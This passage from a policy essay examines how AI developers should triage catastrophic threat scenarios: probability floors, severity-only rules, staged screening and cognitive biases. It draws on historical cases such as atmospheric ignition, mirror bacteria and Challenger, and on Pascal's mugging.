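A more troublesome objection is that this method could justify keeping any threat. With a toll of a billion deaths, E passes whenever the two assumed chances multiply to more than about 1 in 110 million, and an analyst who wants to keep E can easily choose numbers that do. Ord and colleagues consider someone who worries that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. They answer that, without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two dangers cancel out. This is a good reason to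 have a causal-pathway test, which would exclude F but not E, because someone can explain how E would happen.

A second, independent argument does help with E. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both are flawed only 1 time in a million, and E's expected loss drops back to about 1.1 deaths a year. The physicists who assessed whether the LHC could create a dangerous black hole used three arguments, arguing that such a black hole would evaporate, that a stable one would keep an electric charge that made it easier to rule out, and that if both arguments were wrong, black holes from natural collisions would already have destroyed dense stars.

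This is more convincing than an extremely small number. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of those physicists, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰. The chance that someone made a mistake in reaching such a figure is far larger than the figure itself.

A team can therefore be reasonably confident in dropping a threat like E if it has several independent arguments of this kind, but a quick estimate at triage doesn't provide them.

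### What happened when scientists studied remote threats

A triage team seldom finds out that it was wrong to discard a threat. The flaw in the RHIC argument went unnoticed for five years of operation, even though outsiders could read the safety report. If a company rejects a threat in a meeting and records no reasons, outsiders have nothing to check. University scientists, governments or rival developers sometimes study the threat anyway, but a danger can be known for years before anyone examines it properly.

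Mirror bacteria are an example. These are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. Several scientists had raised the possible dangers, but *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) reports that nobody had completed a thorough analysis. Its 38 authors included specialists in immunology, ecology and biosecurity, and some had hoped to create such organisms themselves. Most initially doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk.

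The analysis changed their minds. They concluded that they could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that the dangers were not extraordinary. They gave no probability of catastrophe. Scientists disagree about how long it would take to make such an organism. An article in Think Global Health by some of the same authors gives 10 to 30 years, while *The story of mirror life* (2025) reports estimates of 10 to 50.

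If someone had asked these specialists for a probability before they studied the threat, a probability floor might well have excluded it. Studying it gave them a reason to change their view. But nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so it isn't clear whether their original scepticism or their later concern was closer to the truth. They could also recommend a policy without estimating a probability because they thought that creating these organisms would bring limited benefits, most of which scientists could get in other ways. An AI developer that withheld a useful model would usually give up more.

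Another group of scientists became less worried about a remote catastrophe after studying it. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the physicist Edward Teller suggested at a 1942 meeting in Berkeley that an atomic bomb might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Nitrogen nuclei in the air would fuse and release energy, which would heat more air and cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere burned.

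Hans Bethe, another physicist at the meeting, worked through the idea and found it "just incredibly unlikely", he recalled in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. According to Nautilus, he told an interviewer in 1982 that he hadn't believed it "from the first minute". Teller still had Emil Konopinski, who was very good at such calculations, work on the problem at Los Alamos.

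Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the summary of a 1946 report by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin. They calculated that hot air would lose energy through radiation faster than fusion could supply it, whatever the temperature. Where they were unsure of the physics, they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They could compare the energy gained with the energy lost, so they did not have to estimate a probability. Even so, they asked for more work because the argument was complex and the experimental data were poor.

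A probability screen based on Bethe's first impression would have given the right answer. The full calculation was still useful because it replaced one expert's judgement with reasons that other physicists could check. The calculation concerned a physical process that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. For an AI-assisted attack, analysts may be able to find a similar limit on a particular step, such as the amount of material an attacker would need, but rarely on the whole scenario.

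Probability may have influenced the final decision. The writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, would have stopped work if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than about three in a million, though Nautilus describes this story as alleged. More than two billion people were alive then, so a three-in-a-million chance would have meant an expected loss of over 6,000 lives.

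Expert calculations are sometimes wrong. In 1954 weapons designers from Los Alamos predicted that the Castle Bravo test would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout irradiated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. Ord and colleagues use this case to show that experts can miss something important even when they know the stakes are high.

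We can't infer from these two cases how often study overturns a first impression, because people remember the remote threats that became famous, and nobody keeps a list of the ones that scientists looked into and forgot.

### Who gains from a low estimate

A developer that calls a threat unlikely can avoid modelling it, and perhaps avoid adding safeguards or delaying a release. This incentive can affect the estimate even if nobody lies. Ord and colleagues describe expectation bias, the tendency to arrive at the answer one wanted, and suggest it is a particular danger when analysts can choose between several incomplete models.

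*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA had dismissed warnings against the launch from Roger Boisjoly and other engineers. The engineers had no large statistical trials to support a precise probability, so an organisation that insisted on one could easily reject their warning. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less evidence people should need before taking a warning seriously. It recommends considering who is raising the concern when deciding whether a warning meets that lower bar.

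By that standard, the warning about mirror bacteria deserves extra weight, because some of the scientists were arguing against work they had hoped to do.

Incentives can also make people exaggerate a threat's probability. Ord and colleagues note that a protester may want to find danger just as an advocate wants to find safety, and a safety team may want a larger budget. At triage, though, an exaggerated probability at least leads to a study that may correct it.

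If triage ignored probability, a company that wanted to avoid studying a threat could still drop it below the severity floor by estimating 900 deaths instead of 1,100. This may be harder to get away with when outsiders can check the severity, as they could have checked the position of the generators at Fukushima. But an AI scenario's death toll can be almost as speculative as its probability.

The evidence that incentives distort AI triage is thin. We can't infer from one shuttle disaster and a general human bias how often developers underestimate threats, and when OpenAI dropped persuasion it did not say that manipulation was unlikely. The incentive is still a good reason not to let the company's own analysts decide alone. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team assess the danger objectively and another argue that it is real, with the teams repeatedly criticising each other's work.

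### What a study costs and what it can save

Studying a threat usually takes few resources compared with the harm the catastrophe would do. Three people wrote the report on igniting the atmosphere, and the scientists who studied mirror bacteria did not have to make any. Governments spend large sums on assessing asteroid impacts, although Ord and colleagues put the yearly chance of a large one at about 1 in a billion, the same as E's.

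But a study helps only if it changes what somebody does, so it shouldn't be credited with saving everyone the catastrophe would have killed. Nordhaus similarly argues that if no policy could prevent the very worst asteroid impacts, they should not affect the choice of policy, however terrible they would be.

Suppose that modelling a threat has a 1 in 100 chance of leading a developer to adopt a safeguard that halves the risk. The average benefit is then the expected loss divided by 200:

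| Scenario | Expected deaths per year | Average lives saved per year by modelling it |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1,000 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 0.01 |
| E, estimate taken at face value | 1 | 0.005 |
| E, allowing for a flawed argument | 101 | 0.5 |

Modelling C would be worth a great deal of effort. For E, the benefit of modelling varies a hundredfold depending on whether the team trusts the original estimate, so it makes sense to check that estimate before building a full threat model. A developer could probably justify modelling any one of these threats on its own, but it can't justify modelling every threat on a long list, because the same analysts would have to do all the work.

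## The argument that ignoring probability wastes effort, and staged screening as a reply

An analyst can write severe scenarios much faster than a team can study them. After describing a criminal gang's attack on one city's water supply, the analyst can move it to fifty other cities, replace the gang with a disgruntled employee, or raise the death toll by assuming that the hospitals fail too. Each version takes minutes to write and meets a threshold of 1,000 deaths, but finding out whether it could happen takes months.

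People who want probability in triage argue that screening by severity alone wastes effort, because modelling one threat means not modelling another. On the assumptions used earlier, modelling scenario C would save an average of five lives a year, and modelling E would save 0.005 if the estimate for E is right. A team that considers only severity would start with E, because E would kill ten times as many people as C.

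Safeguards against unlikely threats can also burden legitimate users. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) gives the example of a model that helps a trained biologist design gene-editing experiments, which could contribute to a dangerous new pathogen or to a medicine. If users asked a million legitimate biology questions a day, a filter that wrongly blocked 1 in 1,000 would turn away 1,000 a day, with no benefit to anyone if the threat was never real.

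The burden that safeguards place on users is a weaker objection to leaving probability out of triage than the loss of analysts' time. A full threat model includes a probability estimate, so a developer can decide against a safeguard if the estimate is tiny. Users bear the burden only if the developer adds the safeguard before finishing the threat model or never makes the estimate, but the analysts' time is spent in either case.

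Modellers can also avoid some of the waste without estimating probability. Murray and colleagues removed near-duplicates before modelling cyberattacks, and doing the same with the fifty water supplies would reduce them to one or two. They also modelled some threats in pairs, such as ransomware attacks on small and large companies, to see whether AI lets criminals attack better-defended targets. Modellers can probably reuse much of the first model in such a pair for the second, so the second should take less time.

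### What a threat model costs

The best published evidence on how much work AI threat modelling takes comes from this cyber research. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, one risk model can require up to a month of part-time work from each expert. If the nine experts in the ransomware study each worked half-time for a month, their estimates alone took four and a half person-months. Analysts also had to build the scenario, collect records of past attacks and run the discussions.

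Other fields spend similar or greater amounts of time and money on expert judgment. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) report in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round expert survey typically takes three to four months, and that each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. A 1990 risk assessment of five American nuclear plants used several hundred experts over several years.

Lorenz and Fritz tested whether language models could replace the experts. They gave each model five expert roles and asked it to predict how often various AI agents would succeed at hacking tasks. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, missed the true success rates by about 4 to 6 percentage points on average. But the ranges that the simulated experts considered plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. As in the ransomware study, some of the models' largest disagreements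 with human panels were about open-ended counts.

Simulated experts would therefore save time on the estimates, but people would still have to check the results and make sure that the scenario makes sense. If simulated experts reduced the total work enough, a team could model every severe threat on a list of moderate length and would not need triage.

### Pascal's mugging

The thought experiment in *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) takes the effort argument to its extreme. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but can make the number of victims vastly larger by adding a few symbols to a mathematical expression, which makes the story only slightly more complicated. If a listener lowers the probability only in line with the added complexity, the claimed harm grows much faster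 than the probability shrinks.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, retold this as a dialogue with the mathematician Blaise Pascal. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to repay Pascal by magic. Pascal puts the chance that he will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for a wallet whose contents are worth one happy day:

1,000 quadrillion days × 1/(10 quadrillion) = 100 days

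Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet. The mugger named the reward after hearing the probability, so he could have made it large enough to offset any probability above zero.

Someone who wants a threat studied could exploit the expected-loss rule in the same way, by waiting for the analyst's probability and then raising the claimed death toll until the product of the two passes the cutoff. The severity-only rule is even easier to exploit, because the claimant doesn't have to make up for a low probability.

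Philosophers have suggested several ways for Pascal to justify keeping his wallet. He could hold that value has an upper limit, so extra happy days eventually add almost nothing and the mugger can't offer enough. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) illustrate a drawback of this view in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

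A person who believes in an upper limit on how good things can get will eventually stop trading, but must then refuse a vastly longer life because it is 0.1% less likely. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who rejects both this refusal and the reckless final gamble must give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. They are especially sceptical of a limit on how bad things can get, since another year of suffering seems to matter no less after many earlier ones.

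A triage team can avoid most of this problem because the world's population limits the death toll. With about 8 billion people alive, a threat needs a chance of at least 1 in 800 million a year to cause an average of 10 deaths a year. Under the expected-loss rule, the team can drop anything less likely, however frightening it sounds. The limit disappears if the team also counts people who might live in the future. *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* uses that possibility to construct a version of the mugging that relies on plausible facts about the long-term future instead of magic.

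Pascal could also give less credence to larger claims when the mugger offers no more evidence for them. He starts to do this in Bostrom's dialogue, where he puts a 1 in 1,000 chance on the mugger repaying ten times the wallet's contents but thinks repayment of 2,000 times much less likely. His reason is that he doubts the mugger has the money. *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*, from the charity evaluator GiveWell, defends a general form of this caution and offers it as a solution to the mugging. *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues the dialogue with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of what a choice is worth.

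In triage, this means that raising a claimed toll from 1,000 to a million should not make a threat a thousand times more important if the only new evidence is the claim itself. Ord and colleagues used the possibility of error to argue that very small probability estimates are often too low. Their correction addresses a different mistake, so an analyst can distrust both a confident estimate of 1 in a billion and an unsupported claim of a billion deaths. But when good independent evidence supports the severity, as it does for pandemics, a high toll is no reason to doubt the threat.

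The simplest defence for triage is the causal-pathway test. The mugger's only mechanism is magic, so his claim fails the test without any argument about probability. But E passes, and a skilled writer can state a pathway for hundreds of other remote threats, so the test still leaves the team with too much to study.

Most of the AI threats in dispute are not Pascal's muggings. An Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Pascal's mugging*, says that people misapply the term to anything with high stakes, regardless of its probability. Scenario C, at 1 in 100,000 a year, is 100 billion times more likely than the mugger's promise. *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* (Kokotajlo, 2018) argues that it is hard to find a principle that rejects work on long-term risks without also rejecting seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. It also describes as naive the view that preventing extinction should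 come before everything else even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

### How staged screening would work

Staged screening is a compromise in which a team considers probability before building full threat models, but only after someone has taken a short look at each threat. It could work like this:

1. The team keeps every scenario that could kill at least 1,000 people and merges near-duplicates.
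2. An analyst spends about half a month on a scoping study of each scenario. The study sets out the causal pathway, identifies the largest obstacle and considers whether an AI model would help anyone overcome it.
3. The analyst places the scenario in a broad probability band, with a lowest and highest plausible value.
4. The team builds full models of the threats with the largest expected loss at the high end of their range.
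5. The other threats go on a watch list, with the reason for setting each one aside and a trigger that would reopen it.

Scenario C shows why the fourth step uses the high end. A scoping study probably couldn't settle whether C's chance is 1 in 3 million or 1 in 4,000 a year. At 1 in 4,000 it would average 25,000 deaths a year, so the team would model it. Scenario D would average only 20 deaths a year even if its chance were ten times the best guess, so the team would put C ahead of D.

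Using the high end favours threats that analysts know little about. That is reasonable when a full model would resolve the uncertainty, but it also gives people a reason to keep a scenario vague. A scenario should therefore go no further than the scoping study until someone can state its pathway.

Developers already use something like triggers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that several companies have tiered thresholds that prompt safeguards well before a risk becomes intolerable. In 2025, for example, Microsoft rated a model medium risk if it gave some help to an expert developing a known weapon, and critical if it greatly lowered the barriers for someone with little skill. A team could use the lower tier as a trigger for a full threat model.

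OpenAI's Research Categories already work partly as a watch list. Meta's 2025 framework had a more general trigger. According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta promised to do new threat modelling if it expected a model to significantly exceed the best existing capabilities, and to run periodic exercises. Stelling and colleagues wanted Meta to publish the risk models it had not prioritised.

A trigger is most useful when it matches the reason for the original decision:

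| Reason for setting the threat aside | Possible trigger |
|---|---|
| Attackers need a skill that models lack | A model passes a test of that skill |
| Attackers need a scarce material | Specialists report a substitute or a new supplier |
| No group seems interested | Police or intelligence agencies report an attempt |
| Nobody can state a pathway | A researcher proposes one |

### Forty scenarios and sixty analyst-months

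Whether the scoping studies are worth the time they take depends on the numbers. Suppose a team has 40 severe scenarios, of which 8 matter most, but it doesn't know which 8. A full model takes 6 analyst-months, a scoping study takes half an analyst-month, and the team has 60 analyst-months in total.

If the team picks scenarios at random, it has time for 10 full models. One scenario in five matters, so it will model 2 of the 8 that matter on average. Scoping all 40 scenarios first takes 20 months and leaves 40 months, enough for 6 full models with 4 months to spare. Scoping first is therefore better if, on average, more than 2 of those 6 models cover threats that matter, a success rate above one third.

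A scoping study can achieve this without being very accurate. Suppose it flags 60% of the threats that matter and 30% of the others, and the team picks 6 of the flagged threats at random to model in full. On average, the study flags 4.8 of the 8 threats that matter and 9.6 of the other 32, so one third of the flagged threats matter. The team then catches 2 on average, the same as with blind choice. Under these assumptions, scoping catches more than blind choice if the study is more than twice as likely to flag a threat that matters as one that doesn't. If it flagged 70% of the threats that matter and 20% of the others, the team would catch 2.8 on average.

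Nobody knows the true inputs. Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to such uncertain, safety-critical decisions. They describe robust decision making as an alternative, in which analysts test an option against many possible futures. The table does this on a small scale by changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Full models without scoping | Threats that matter caught | Full models after scoping | Success rate scoping must exceed |
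|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 6 | 33% |
| A scoping study takes a quarter of a month | 10 | 2 | 8 | 25% |
| A scoping study takes a month | 10 | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| The budget is 120 months | 20 | 4 | 16 | 25% |
| The budget is 30 months | 5 | 1 | 1 | Cannot win |
| The list has 100 scenarios, and 8 still matter | 10 | 0.8 | 1 | 80% |
| 24 of the 40 scenarios matter | 10 | 6 | 6 | Cannot win |
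| A full model takes 1.5 months | 40 | 8 | 26 | Cannot win |
| The team's first impressions are right 4 times in 10 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 67% |

Scoping is the worse choice when it uses up most of the available time, when most of the threats matter anyway, or when full models take so little time that the team could build them all. The row with 100 scenarios is the most worrying because it is easy to invent more threats. In that case, the team would spend 50 of its 60 months on short studies and have time for only one full model. The team should group related scenarios first and scope each group once.

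Comparing scoping with blind choice makes scoping look better than it should, because real analysts have some knowledge. The last row shows that if their first impressions are right 4 times in 10, scoping is worthwhile only if two thirds of the threats chosen after it are ones that matter. The case for scoping depends on how much half a month of work improves on a first impression, and there is little direct evidence of this for AI threats. The scientists who studied mirror bacteria changed their minds, but their analysis was far more thorough than a scoping study.

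The count of full models also leaves out the records that scoping produces. The team would have a written pathway and a named obstacle for all 40 threats, whereas blind choice would leave 30 unstudied. Even if both methods caught the same number of important threats, scoping would be better, provided the team used those records.

### Where staged screening can fail

In the more favourable example, scoping catches an average of 2.8 of the 8 threats that matter. The other 5.2, which is most of them, are still on the watch list, so neglecting the list would be a serious mistake.

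Keeping the list of 34 threats current takes a lot of time. If the 60 months are a yearly budget, a new scoping study of each threat would use 17 of them, nearly as much as three full models. The 4 months left over are enough for only 8 repeat studies a year, so repeating all 34 would take more than four years. That is too slow when models' hacking skills can change greatly within nine months, as they did in AISI's tests. Triggers help the team decide which threats to reopen first, but a trigger such as "a model passes this test" works only if someone runs the test. Each entry needs a named person responsible for checking it, and the team needs to reserve time for the threats it reopens.

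Scoping studies can also end up screening threats by probability. An analyst with two weeks and a long list will be tempted to dismiss threats as "unlikely" without studying them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that its selection favoured historically common scenarios. It defends this choice for the next 12 months, when new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the total risk, but advises modelling rare, extreme outcomes separately. A team could use the same method to select pandemic scenarios without noticing that its justification applies only to a year of ordinary cybercrime.

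Staged screening still uses probability in triage, but its supporters can argue that the judgement comes later, rests on a written study and uses a range instead of a single guess. These differences matter only if the team enforces them, for example by refusing to put a threat on the watch list until the analyst has named an obstacle and someone outside the team has checked it. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies may game the categories that regulators use to sort AI systems, and a developer could misuse a low-probability band in the same way.

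The team could also test its screening by using one of the six full models on a threat chosen at random from those that scoping did not flag. In the favourable example, a flagged threat has a 47% chance of being important and an unflagged one about 9%, so each test would mean modelling about 0.4 fewer important threats on average. One test would reveal little, but a series of them would show whether the scoping studies were missing threats that prove serious when fully modelled.

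Better scoping can't help with a threat that the severity floor removes before the studies begin. The floor removes Scenario B, for example, although B averages more deaths than A. The team could add a second route that admits any harm averaging at least 10 deaths a year. The team would then have to estimate probability at the start, but frequent harms have records to count, so these estimates would be much easier to make and more reliable than one for C.

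## Whether severity-only screening favours vivid but implausible scenarios

Staged screening starts from written scenarios, and some are more vivid than others. A team that sets probability aside may pick the threats that are easiest to picture and overlook duller ones that are more likely to happen. Psychologists have good evidence that vivid stories distort people's judgement of risk. But much of that evidence comes from people who were estimating probabilities, so adding a probability screen might not help.

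A severity-only rule can favour a scenario because an analyst has added details that make it deadlier but less likely. Suppose an attack on a city's water supply would kill 900 people, just below the floor of 1,000. An analyst adds that the hospitals lose power in the same week, which raises the toll to 2,000, so the scenario now qualifies. If the hospitals would lose power in only 1 attack in 10, the longer version accounts for 200 expected deaths per attack, compared with 900 for the original. A team that ignores probability would still select the longer version and exclude the original.

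### Why detail makes a threat seem more likely

A chain of events can't be more likely than its final event, because whenever the whole chain happens, the final event happens too. People often judge the chain to be more likely, an error that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described in 1983 and called the conjunction fallacy.

They tested 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break down. The longer story got an average estimate more than three times as high. Tversky and Kahneman found smaller gaps on other questions, including one that they put to 245 students:

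| Outcome | Who answered | Outcome alone | With a cause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The superpowers suspend relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% (Soviet invasion of Poland) |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% (sharp rise in oil prices) |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% (earthquake in California) |

Adding a motive can also make a scenario seem more likely. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. When the list included his having killed an employee, 23% ranked that above his being a drug addict. When it instead said he had killed the employee *to stop him talking to the police*, 50% did, although this version cannot be more likely because it excludes every other motive.

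People make the forecasters' error even when the same person answers both questions. In a survey question about heart attacks, 65% of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 *and* had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves, and those who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a breakdown that the others hadn't thought of. If the error were only a failure of imagination, triage teams should worry less about overrating vivid threats than about underrating plainly worded ones.

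### Whether people ignore the odds of a frightening outcome

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) described a different problem, which he called probability neglect. When an outcome arouses strong emotions, he argued, people think about how bad it would be and hardly notice how likely it is. His clearest evidence came from Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), in which people stated how much they would pay to avoid an imaginary experiment. The median answers were:

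| What might happen | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| A painful but harmless electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The chance of a shock rose 99-fold, but the payment rose by less than half.

Later evidence is mixed. In another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. 70% chose the kiss when they had only a 1% chance of getting what they chose, and 35% did when they were certain to get it. When Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated this with 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2*, the figures were 47% and 51%, a small difference in the opposite direction. FORRT's online catalogue entry, *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, lists no other replication, so the shock result has not been tested in the same way. In *A shocking experiment*, people chose between lotteries with real electric shocks and treated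 probabilities much as people in earlier studies had when they stood to lose money.

Sunstein's own experiment was inconclusive. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. A tenfold higher risk raised the average payment from $71 to $194 when he described the cancer plainly, and from $133 to $241 when he described it in gruesome terms. Probability had less effect with the gruesome description, as he had predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant.

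The best support comes from *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014), in which students chose between drugs with different possible side effects and between possible losses of money. The sums were what each student had said they would pay to avoid those side effects, but students expected the side effects to upset them more. In one study of 96 students, a rule that avoids the worst outcome and ignores probability best described 76% of them when they chose between drugs, but only 21% when they chose between sums of money. Students still didn't ignore the odds of side effects completely. They had to click on a box to see each piece of information, and in the drug problems they looked at probabilities about four times per choice, only slightly less often than at outcomes.

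Probability neglect is therefore probably real in some settings, but its size is uncertain, and most of these participants were students making personal choices. A related finding is more troubling for triage because it doesn't depend on fear. Sunstein cites a study by Kunreuther and colleagues in which each person saw only one risk, and people would pay about the same for insurance whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. A team that considers threats one at a time could make the same mistake, which matters because applying a probability floor requires telling such numbers apart.

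Sunstein, a leading critic of probability neglect, makes an exception when nobody can assign a probability. He suggests that people might then do well to concentrate on the worst case, so he could accept a choice based on severity for some AI threats.

### Multiplying the steps, and multiplying them wrongly

The usual way to deflate a vivid story is to estimate each step and multiply. If a plot needs seven steps and each has an 80% chance of success, the whole plot succeeds about one time in five. At 50% a step, it succeeds less than one time in a hundred:

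0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21

0.5⁷ ≈ 0.008

This is useful because each step of a good story can seem believable even when the whole is improbable. But the calculation assumes that the steps are unrelated, that attackers get one try at each, and that only one route leads to the harm. The next table keeps the seven steps and the average 50% chance of success per step on a first try, and changes one assumption at a time.

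| Assumption | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One route, one try at each step, unrelated steps | 0.8% |
| Ten unrelated routes of this kind | 7.5% |
| A second try at any step that fails | 13% |
| Half the attackers succeed at each step 90% of the time, the other half 10% | 24% |

In the last row, skilled attackers succeed at nearly everything and unskilled ones at almost nothing. An analyst who multiplies the average success rates for each step gets an answer 30 times too low. The analyst can correct this by estimating how likely attackers are to complete each step given that they have completed the earlier ones. Nine in ten of the attackers who complete the first step are skilled, so an attacker who gets that far has, on average, an 82% chance of completing the second.

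People can dismiss a threat by dividing it into more steps, just as they can promote one by adding details. Suppose an analyst divides a plan into 20 steps that are each 99% likely to succeed, but cautiously estimates 90% for each. The plan's estimated chance of success falls from 82% to 12%, although nobody has found a new obstacle.

The possibility that a threat could come about in several ways matters most for undramatic threats. Tversky and Kahneman warned that planners who judge probability by writing scenarios will favour outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. A mastermind's attack is an outcome of the first kind. An accident that any of fifty minor faults could cause is of the second kind, and no single version of it makes a compelling story. If the faults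 were independent and each had a 1% chance of causing the accident, the chance of an accident would be about 40%.

### Threats that never reach the list

A screening rule sorts only the threats that somebody has listed. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a 1978 experiment on how well people notice what a list leaves out. Students received a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes, for a car that won't start. The full version had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and mischief, and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

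Students who saw the full tree of reasons a car might not start assigned about 8 failures in 100 to "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches. Allowing for the missing causes would have raised "other" to about 47, but this group assigned it only about twice the original 8. They assigned most of the missing failures to the causes still listed. Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience did almost as badly. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start.

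The participants may have assumed that whoever drew the diagram had included the main causes. That is usually sensible, but a safety team that inherits a short list of threats from a regulator or a rival could assume the same, and might then underestimate both the missing threats and the total risk.

The researchers chose which branches to remove, so the experiment doesn't show which threats people forget when they write their own lists. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. They also tended to overestimate dramatic causes, such as tornadoes, and underestimate unspectacular illnesses that kill one person at a time. If people recall dramatic dangers more easily, they will probably list them more readily too. A team could then leave out a dull threat before applying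 either a severity floor or a probability floor.

### Whether a probability screen removes the bias

Vividness badly distorted one kind of probability judgement, people's estimates of how often others die from various causes. Participants thought homicide killed about as many Americans as stroke, when stroke killed about 11 times as many. Their errors resembled the pattern of news coverage. Two newspapers ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Slovic and colleagues caution that the newspapers may have been following their readers' interests as well as shaping them.

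A probability floor can therefore make the bias worse. Suppose the floor is 1 in 10,000 a year and two threats each have a true chance of 1 in 20,000. If vividness inflates the estimate for one threat as much as mentioning an invasion of Poland inflated the forecasters' estimates, that threat would be rated at about 1 in 6,000 and pass, while the dull one would fail. A severity-only rule would have kept both, provided that both were on the list and deadly enough.

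Enthusiasm for a technology can also distort estimates of its risks. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, which replicated work from 2000, confirmed that people see risk and benefit as opposites. In the original experiment, people who learned that a technology had large benefits then judged its risks to be lower. Staff at an AI company hear a lot about the benefits of their own models, so they could underrate even a frightening threat.

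Confidence is also an unreliable guide to which estimates to trust. When people gave odds of 1,000 to 1 that they had picked the more common of two causes of death, they were right only 81% of the time. A triage team that feels sure a threat's probability is below 1 in 1,000 may be similarly overconfident.

A probability screen helps when a team would otherwise neglect probability. If the team has a reasonable estimate and a written rule for using it, a threat gets no extra weight for being frightening. Records help to correct inflated estimates, as when someone checks a guess about homicide against death statistics. A probability screen should therefore reduce the bias for threats like fraud and ransomware, which have long records. For a novel catastrophe, the team has only its judgement, and the vividness that the screen was supposed to discount may inflate the estimate.

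### Whether AI risk work has favoured dramatic threats

Wisakanto and colleagues come close to accusing AI developers of favouring vivid but implausible scenarios. They argue that current methods often rely on selective testing and undocumented assumptions about which risks matter, and they object to "selective assessment of commonly cited hazards". Their complaint is about familiar hazards rather than vivid ones, but frequent discussion can make a threat both familiar and frightening. Slovic and colleagues describe a case from the 1970s, when biologists publicly raised the remote risks of combining DNA from different organisms. According to an account they quote, "the scarier the scenario, the wider the publicity it received", and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

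Developers can reply that their lists don't seem to favour vivid threats. Nuclear weapons are as vivid as any threat, yet OpenAI has only a research category for them, and Meta treats drone swarms as an emerging risk. Both companies give more attention to the automation of AI research, which is hard to picture. A vivid threat may also be realistic. Forecasters' median estimate of the probability of a human-caused epidemic in a single year is 0.2% to 0.3%, which is too high to dismiss as implausible.

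This reply is convincing for the threats on the lists, but less convincing for those left out. OpenAI and Meta require a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, which favours sudden disasters over gradual damage. OpenAI dropped persuasion, and the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that the European code's drafters had neglected discrimination, a widespread harm with no single dramatic event. These omissions follow from written criteria, so they are weak evidence that vividness misled anyone. Still, the lists lean towards the kind of event people find easiest to imagine.

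### Remedies

Listing hazards systematically would address the problem at its earliest point. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors work through a model's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do and the areas of life it could affect, looking for hazards under each heading. A heading such as "food supply" prompts assessors to consider contamination even if they have no vivid story about it in mind. People still choose the headings and decide how many hazards to put under each, so a team could publish the headings it left empty.

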